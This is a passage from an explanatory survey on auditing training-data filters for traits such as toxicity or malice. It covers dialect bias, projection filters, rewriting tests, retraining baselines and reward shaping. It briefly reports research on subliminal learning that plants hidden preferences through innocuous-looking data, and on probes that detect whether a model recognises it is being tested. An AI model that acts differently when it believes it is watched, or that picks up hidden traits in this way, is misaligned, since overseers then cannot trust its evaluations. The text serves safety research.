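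Filtering also raised loss more on African American tweets than on white-aligned ones, and more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African American tweets, 5.53 against 4.77 for white-aligned ones. The gap of 0.76 means the model gave a typical token in African American tweets less than half as much probability as one in white-aligned tweets (e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47).

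Welbl and colleagues didn't train a model on a random 22% of C4 for comparison, so we don't know how one would have done. Having less data might hurt rare dialects more than common ones, regardless of which documents were removed. This is a less likely explanation for the gender gap, because the unfiltered model did about equally well on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors (3.414 and 3.412), and the gap appeared only after filtering.

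Human raters did find less toxicity in the filtered model's continuations of tweets in both dialects, with no clear difference between the dialects. The Perspective API still reported more toxicity after African American prompts. Of the strictest model's texts that the API still flagged, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who evaluated the model with the same classifier that had filtered its data would have mistaken what was mostly measurement bias for a remaining problem in the model.

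### When the filter reads activations

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing an activation-based score across dialects. It compares several ways of making a trained model, GPT-2, less toxic, rather than filtering a corpus. One method, PPLM, trains a probe on the model's activations to classify toxicity. As the model writes, PPLM uses the probe's gradient to shift those activations away from what the probe classifies as toxic.

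The researchers tested the resulting models on harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned versions with equivalent content, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, without any probe, produced the same pattern.

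Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all the methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments attack minorities, so both the dialect and words for minority identities correlate with the "toxic" label. A probe built from biased examples can learn these associations from activations as easily as another classifier can learn them from words, so using the model's internal state doesn't protect against the bias.

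### A case for keeping some toxic text

Most developers assume that less toxic data makes a safer model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model may need some toxic text to form a separate idea of toxicity, which later training or steering can then suppress. They measure how tangled a feature is by its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf v_j|$$

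Here each **v** is a feature's direction, scaled to length one, so the dot product is a cosine similarity, and the bars take its absolute value. In a toy model with twelve features and only four dimensions, some features must overlap. But a rare feature overlapped less with the others as the researchers added more examples of it.

They then trained small language models on a fixed amount of C4 plus an increasing amount of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. The models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan grew. But linear probes on their activations separated toxic from harmless statements about one percentage point better on average at the largest share than with no 4chan. When steered away from toxicity, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan also wrote less toxic text than the model trained on none, though this benefit shrank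 at high shares.

The paper's experiments used models with a billion parameters and one source of toxic data, which is too little evidence for its claim to definitively answer whether developers should filter toxic text. The training data that included 4chan also contained more text overall and more informal conversation. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum would have shown how much of the improvement depends on toxicity.

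If the result holds up, though, a developer who removes nearly all malicious text before pretraining may get a model whose malice direction overlaps more with other features. Projecting fine-tuning examples onto that direction would then be a less reliable way to identify the malicious ones. No one has tested this, and the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found early in pretraining came from a model trained on ordinary web data.

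### When the topic is the target

Developers sometimes want to filter by topic. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used a word list and a text classifier to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The models lacked the removed knowledge and were hard to teach it, even with fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Their unrelated abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

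Here a filter should remove a virologist's careful review as readily as a terrorist's manual if both contain the same procedure, because the author's attitude doesn't affect what the model can learn to do. A filter that removes harmless-sounding papers on the subject is therefore working as intended, although it may also remove some legitimate biology.

*Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, aimed to change behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues filtered out text about AI, on the theory that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and discussions of misbehaving AIs. The gains were small and largely vanished after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Adding text about well-behaved AIs helped more. Text about AI can portray it as treacherous, helpful or dull, so its topic is a weak guide to the behaviour a model might learn from it, and removing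 all such text also removes the good examples.

A trait is much more like the second target. A developer who wants a less malicious model has no reason to remove every document about crime, and survivors wrote some of the accounts of abuse that rank highly on certain SAE features.

### Which lessons apply to projections

None of these audits ranked a corpus by its projection onto a trait direction, so applying their results to projection filters is an inference, which is stronger for some results than for others.

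Filtering by projection probably doesn't have the same problem with single words. A projection averages over many tokens, so one obscenity in a long medical article will barely move the score. But averaging also means the filter may miss a short harmful passage in a mostly harmless document, as already described for dangerous instructions.

Topic preferences should be weaker in a persona vector than in a quality classifier, because the two groups of responses used to compute the vector answer the same questions. Persona vectors also don't use the human labels that misled toxicity classifiers. But language models write and screen the responses, and the filters that Deas and colleagues tested suggest that a language model's judgement can still show dialect bias.

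The projection difference corrects some of these errors but not others. Suppose a direction adds 0.8 to the score of any text about slavery, and also adds 0.8 to the score of any text in African American English. The three training responses below are all kind and accurate, and the numbers are invented.

| Training response | Its projection | Model's own response | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
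| Advice on renting, in standard English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| History of slavery, in standard English | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Advice on renting, in African American English | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A filter on the raw projection penalises the history answer and the answer in dialect equally. Subtracting the projection of the model's own reply removes the penalty on the history answer, as it did for the thriller, but not on the answer in dialect, unless the model also replied in that dialect.

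So the audits' findings about topic may apply less to the projection difference than their findings about dialect do. Pretraining data can't be corrected for topic this way, because a web page has no prompt for the model to answer.

The effect also depends on how much the filter removes. Dropping the top few percent of a fine-tuning set probably won't stop a model from recognizing insults, since its pretraining data already contained plenty. Kowal and colleagues filtered far more strictly than Welbl and colleagues did even at their strictest, keeping only the safest 5% of the OpenAssistant conversations. But they tested the resulting model on conversation in ordinary English, which wouldn't show whether it had become worse at understanding other varieties of English.

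## How can one find out what a filter removed?

A projection filter produces a list of dropped examples with a score for each, but no explanation of the scores. A developer can check the list using methods that range from an afternoon of reading to dozens of training runs. Suppose a filter for malice has flagged 5,000 of the 100,000 documents in a corpus.

### Reading a random sample

The easiest check is to read some of the flagged documents and count how many have the trait. The readers first need a written definition with examples of hard cases, like the sample ratings that Vetter and colleagues gave their language model. It also helps to mix in documents that the filter kept, without telling the readers which are which, because people who know a filter flagged a text for malice may look harder for malice.

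The sample of flagged documents should be random rather than taken from the top scores. In Goodfire's ranking of preference pairs, the very highest scores were a poor guide to which pairs mattered. If 2,320 of the 5,000 flagged documents are malicious (46%), a random sample of 200 will usually estimate that share to within 7 percentage points.

To find what a filter missed, one has to check the text it kept. Tang and colleagues checked both the text that was rejected and the text that passed when they used a word list to keep animal names out of their subliminal learning data. The list rejected about 25% of the text written by students of teachers with an animal preference, mostly because it contained that animal's name or an associated word. It rejected about 4% of the control students' texts, mostly because they named some other animal. A larger model then read the text that had passed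 and judged whether it still referred to the target animal.

For a rare trait, this second reading takes much more work. Suppose 830 malicious documents remain among the 95,000 that the filter kept. A random sample of 500 would contain about four of them, and a count of four is consistent with anything from roughly 200 to 1,900 missed documents. The filter might have caught anywhere from 54% to 92% of all malicious documents.

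Reading a document also can't establish why it scored highly, since a malicious text may have done so because of its theatrical style. Readers can have the same biases as the annotators who label data for toxicity classifiers, so some readers should know the dialects in the corpus.

### Comparing groups

The next check is to compare how often the filter flags documents of different topics, genres, dialects and lengths.

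| | Dialect group | All other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Flagged | 600 (15%) | 4,400 (4.6%) |
| Flagged and malicious | 120 | 2,200 |
| Flagged but not malicious | 480 | 2,200 |
| All documents that aren't malicious | 3,850 | 93,000 |
| Wrongful flag rate | 480 / 3,850 = 12.5% | 2,200 / 93,000 = 2.4% |

To test whether the filter is biased against the dialect group, one has to compare how often it flags harmless documents inside and outside the group. With the labels in the table, a harmless document in the dialect is five times as likely to be removed as a harmless document outside it. The filter also flags the group more than three times as often overall, but that alone doesn't show bias, because the group might contain more malice. Suppose the labels had instead found malice in 540 of the group's 600 flagged documents, and 3,350 of the group's documents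 were harmless. The flag rates would still be 15% and 4.6%, but the group's wrongful flag rate would be 60 / 3,350 = 1.8%, slightly lower than for everyone else.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common malicious documents are in a group, so a difference between groups doesn't by itself show that the filter is biased. The share is 80% for the dialect group and 50% for the rest. If a group of 4,000 documents contained only 40 malicious ones and the filter treated it exactly like the rest of the corpus, it would catch 29 of them and wrongly flag 94 others. Then 76% of the group's flags would be wrong without any bias.

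An auditor can estimate the wrongful flag rate without an accurate count of missed malice. Assuming that every kept document was harmless would give rates of 12.4% and 2.3%. The auditor needs to sample flagged documents separately from each group, because a random 200 would include only about 24 in the dialect. With 100 labels from each group, the estimates would be roughly 11% to 14% and 2% to 3%, which is precise enough to establish the difference.

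Something other than dialect may still explain the gap. Suppose the auditor splits the harmless documents by genre and finds that many of those in the dialect are song lyrics.

| Harmless documents | Wrongly flagged, dialect group | Wrongly flagged, others |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | 400 of 1,850 (21.6%) | 630 of 3,000 (21.0%) |
| Everything else | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 1,570 of 90,000 (1.7%) |

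The filter flags harmless lyrics at almost the same rate in both groups, but lyrics are more common in the dialect group. If they were as rare there as in the other group, the dialect group's wrongful flag rate would be 4.6%, so the difference in genre accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points between the groups. Anyone repairing the filter should therefore start with lyrics. Whatever the cause, the filter removes an eighth of the dialect speakers' harmless documents.

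An auditor can also test many surface features at once. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses linear probes to study what models represent about a text's authorship, and compares the probes with classifiers that use only words, short sequences of characters, or 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation. The tests hold out whole groups of sources, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising a source from its training data. An auditor could train the same simple classifiers to predict a filter's flags. If length and punctuation predicted most of the flags, the filter would need a closer look, though malicious documents might just be longer.

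### Finding features that nobody suspected

These comparisons cover only the features that someone thought of. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly, using SAE features to find out what a preference dataset would teach before training a model on it. They looked for features that separate accepted answers from rejected ones in about 260,000 pairs.

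They first grouped SAE features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters. For pair *i* and cluster *m*, they calculated

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf 1[r_{i,g}>0.01]\Big)$$

Here $R_m$ is the set of features in the cluster, $c_{i,g}$ is the share of tokens in the accepted answer on which feature *g* fires, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same share for the rejected answer. Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A positive *u* means that more of the cluster's features are active in the accepted answer than in the rejected one.

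Next, they sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the features active in *either* answer. Grouping by the difference between the answers would have made a test for that difference circular. For every group and cluster, they compared the average *u* inside the group with the average outside it. This removes general differences that hold across groups. For example, accepted answers may be longer overall and so activate more features.

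Across clusters, the method's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how a Llama-3.1-8B model's answers changed after DPO. A second version, which starts from features of the prompt, explained 58%. The tests also suggested that the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

Individual findings need more caution, because 814 clusters and 512 groups allow more than 400,000 comparisons. Bhalla and colleagues keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data, but half of all chance results would pass that test. Their ranking protects better against chance results because it uses the smaller of the two halves' effects.

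The same test could compare flagged documents with kept ones on the same topic. It might find, for example, that among documents about abuse, the flagged ones are more often written in the first person. That would still be a correlation, and some other feature of first-person accounts might raise their scores.

### Rewriting and rescoring

To find out whether a feature itself raises the score, one can change that feature, leave everything else alone and score the text again. Language models make this cheap, but they rarely leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting each text twice. They tested the idea on reward models, which score answers for preference training, but it applies to any score *s*. For a text *y* that has the feature, the effect is

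$$\delta = s\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-s\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite without the feature, and the second rewrite puts the feature back. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so its habits tend to cancel.

In one test, typos were added to film reviews that began with a vowel, and the aim was to measure how much the initial vowel affected the reward. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because the typos are corrected in both. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

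Suppose a harmless document in the dialect scores 1.8, a standard English version scores 1.1, and a version rewritten back into the dialect scores 1.5. The dialect then accounts for 0.4 of the original 0.7 drop, and the other 0.3 comes from changes such as corrected spelling.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, and that these side effects and the feature affect the score additively. The first assumption is doubtful for dialect, since a model may write fluent standard English but a caricature of the dialect. The auditor should have speakers of the dialect read the rewrites.

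The reverse test keeps the style and changes the content. For a malice filter, one could rewrite a villain's murder plot as equally theatrical plans for a surprise party. If the score hardly falls, the filter is responding to the style.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used rewriting to test a linear probe meant to detect whether a prompt was testing the model or came from a real user. The probe's training data contrasted benchmark questions with chat messages, which also differ in format. When a language model rewrote real users' messages as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A formal, academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than formality.

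Some of the rewritten prompts accidentally contained answers, and until Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests. She then trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, which lowered the error rate on the rewritten messages to 7.2%. This may understate the error rate, because the training data included other messages from the same rewriter, and the probe could have learned to recognise its style.

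Language models do leave such a style. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) trained a classifier on word counts to tell original mathematics problems from one model's rewrites of them. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 on that model's rewrites and 0.80 on rewrites by another company's model. An auditor who compares originals with single rewrites may therefore be measuring how much the filter favors machine-written prose.

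A filter can also pass a rewriting test that is too easy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) paraphrased answers to check whether a probe detected correctness or style. Paraphrasing accounted for only 5.4% of the variation in the relevant activations, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. But each paraphrase only added an opening such as "Simply put" to the original answer. The result rules out sensitivity to those openings, but the test didn't cover tone or dialect.

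### Taking a direction out of the score

If style has a direction of its own, one can subtract it from the trait direction and rank the documents again. With a trait direction **v** and a style direction **w**, both of length one, the corrected direction is

$$\mathbf v' = \mathbf v-(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf w)\,\mathbf w$$

scaled back to length one. In the earlier example, **v** was (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the second coordinate stood for bluntness. Removing (0, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0, 0). The projection difference becomes 1.5 for the dangerous dose and 0 for the blunt but correct verdict on a business plan, which had previously tied.

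The correction depends on how well the style direction isolates style. Suppose the researcher builds it from blunt and gentle texts, but the blunt ones are also more malicious, so that **w** is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The corrected direction is then (0.8, −0.6, 0), so bluntness lowers a text's score. If the dangerous advice were as blunt as the business verdict, its difference of (1.5, 2, 0) would score 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, and the filter would let it through.

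One can check whether a correction helps by labeling the documents that enter or leave the flagged list. If 700 of the 5,000 flagged documents are replaced, and 15% of those leaving and 50% of those entering are malicious, the new list contains 245 more malicious documents. Removing random directions, or directions computed from shuffled labels, shows how much the list changes when the direction has no meaning.

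A direction may also capture more than the trait it is named after. Bhalla and colleagues built separate scores for bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes, then used each one to alter DPO training. A string search can count such formatting, so they didn't need a judge to measure the changes. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Linear probes behaved like general style detectors, even though the training data for each included another kind of formatting as a negative example. SAE features had fewer side effects but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest correcting a narrow concept for the broader one it belongs to, but leave this to future work.

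### Retraining with better controls

The checks so far don't show whether the dropped documents affected the model. To find out, one has to retrain without them and compare the result with the random-removal baseline.

Without this baseline, a filter can look better than it is, as in Rosser and Lee's planted test, or worse. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested filters that detect mislabelled examples without using activations. On one corpus, filtering raised a classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by only 0.013 over no filtering. But the score was 0.135 higher than with random removal, because removing data at random lowered it a lot.

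Comparing a filter with random removal doesn't control for topic. If a malice filter mostly drops crime stories, it should be compared with removing the same number of *unflagged* crime stories of similar genre and length. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time when trained on all the data, 17% after random removal, 10% after topic-matched removal and 8% after filtering. Filtering lowers the rate by nine points more than random removal does, but removing stories on the same topic accounts for seven of those points.

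The remaining two points could be noise, because retraining results vary widely. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a language-model auditor dropped one of 1,200 training examples, and in one of three training runs the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with three runs per condition the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.4 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 18 runs per condition.

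A more specific experiment uses the hand labels. Of the documents the filter flagged, 2,320 were labeled malicious and 2,680 harmless. One can retrain the model once without the malicious documents and once without 2,320 of the harmless ones. If the second model also improves more than its topic-matched control, then some harmless-looking text, perhaps sarcasm or role-play, does teach the trait.

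Removing only the highest-ranked examples also tests only the top of the ranking. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) ranked training examples by a quality score that involved no activations, split them into four equal groups, and trained a separate model on each. The F1 score rose steadily from 0.285 for the lowest group to 0.411 for the highest. The same test could be run with examples ranked by projection, using groups matched by topic. If projections measure what an example teaches, the trait should also rise steadily from the lowest group to the highest.

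Even a careful retraining experiment covers only one stage of training. When Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to remove questionable fan fiction from DPO data, DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, and suspect that related DPO examples strengthened what the model had already learned in that stage.

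### Replacing examples, and other alternatives

The flagged examples may be the ones that cause the trait even if dropping them does little. Google DeepMind removed date confusion by replacing certain answers, but dropping those answers did not remove it. An audit should therefore include a model trained with new responses to the flagged prompts. It should also include a control model trained with new responses to random prompts, since any large set of well-behaved answers might help.

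Web documents have no responses to replace, but a developer can add good documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this helped more than filtering. Doing both helped only slightly more, which according to the study doesn't justify the trouble of filtering a huge corpus and the risk of losing useful text.

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to keep a model from learning a trait without dropping whole examples. They planted five traits in the fine-tuning and DPO data of Llama-3.1-8B, altering about 5% of each dataset. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of mentioning goblins. They computed each trait direction as a difference of means, then intervened during DPO.

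*Token filtering* removes individual words with high projections and trains on what is left. *Steering during training*, one of the original uses of persona vectors, adds the trait direction to the model's activations so that training shifts the model less toward the trait. *Inoculation prompting* has the same aim, but it uses a training prompt that asks for the trait, for example by telling the model to use "goblin" several times as a metaphor. The model can then learn to associate the goblins with the request, which developers leave out after training.

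*Reward shaping* changes how much the model learns from each pair. In DPO, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\lambda\,(s^{+}-s^{-})\big)$$

where Δ measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the accepted answer, β is a constant, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the trait scores of the accepted and rejected answers. The strength of the update is proportional to one minus the value of σ. At the start of training Δ is 0, so without shaping the factor is 0.5 for every pair. With λ = 1, it falls to 0.12 for a pair whose accepted answer scores 2 points higher on the trait, and rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher. The first pair now teaches about a quarter as much as before, while the second teaches almost twice as much.

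All four methods could reduce the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable for the diffuse ones, even though the directions detected traits well. Their AUROCs were between 0.97 and 1.00 on held-out responses written in the same way as those used to build them. A filter can cut out the single word "goblin", but formality is spread through vocabulary and sentence structure, so much of it survives when the highest-scoring words are gone. The comparison omits dropping whole examples because a perfect filter of that kind would just have restored the unaltered data.

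A later experiment included it, using a problem nobody had planted. DPO had made several models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues built a refusal direction from the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored furthest above the accepted one along this direction. For reward shaping, they used the same scores to favour refusal.

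| Training | Harmful responses, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses, Tulu 3 70B | Harmless requests answered, Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 7.4% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 19.7% | 97.6% |
| DPO without the top 5% | 15.6% | 96.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 85.6% |

Filtering worked well and reduced helpfulness less than reward shaping did. The comparison lacks a random-removal baseline, although dropping a random 5% would probably have changed little. The target was refusal, as with Goodfire's filter, and refusal may be unusually easy to filter. Reward shaping had a larger effect because it weakens the examples that push the model away from refusal and also pushes the model towards it, as swapping the labels on pairs does.

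Reward shaping and steering still depend on the trait direction. If the direction includes a theatrical manner, shaping will discourage harmless theatrical answers too, though it won't delete them. Inoculation prompting avoids this problem by describing the trait in words, but Bhalla and colleagues couldn't get consistent improvements from it in the refusal experiments.

### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

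Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to estimate a dataset's effect beforehand. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's last-token activations across the training examples. They add a multiple α of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and use the resulting behaviour to predict the effect of training on the dataset. The method uses neither a trait direction nor a contrast between groups.

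One test of the method used datasets that shift a model's preferences through subliminal learning. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
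| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low, and the fourth predicts a rise where training caused a collapse. Wang and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer can't choose α this way before training the model. Still, the panda forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for the training, and it revealed a change that reading the data did not.

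An auditor could make one forecast from the flagged documents and another from unflagged documents on the same topics, and retrain only if the forecasts differ. This would be a new use of the method, since the training sets in these preference tests contained only biased examples. Wang and colleagues leave mixtures of biased and ordinary data, and the contribution of any single example, to later work.
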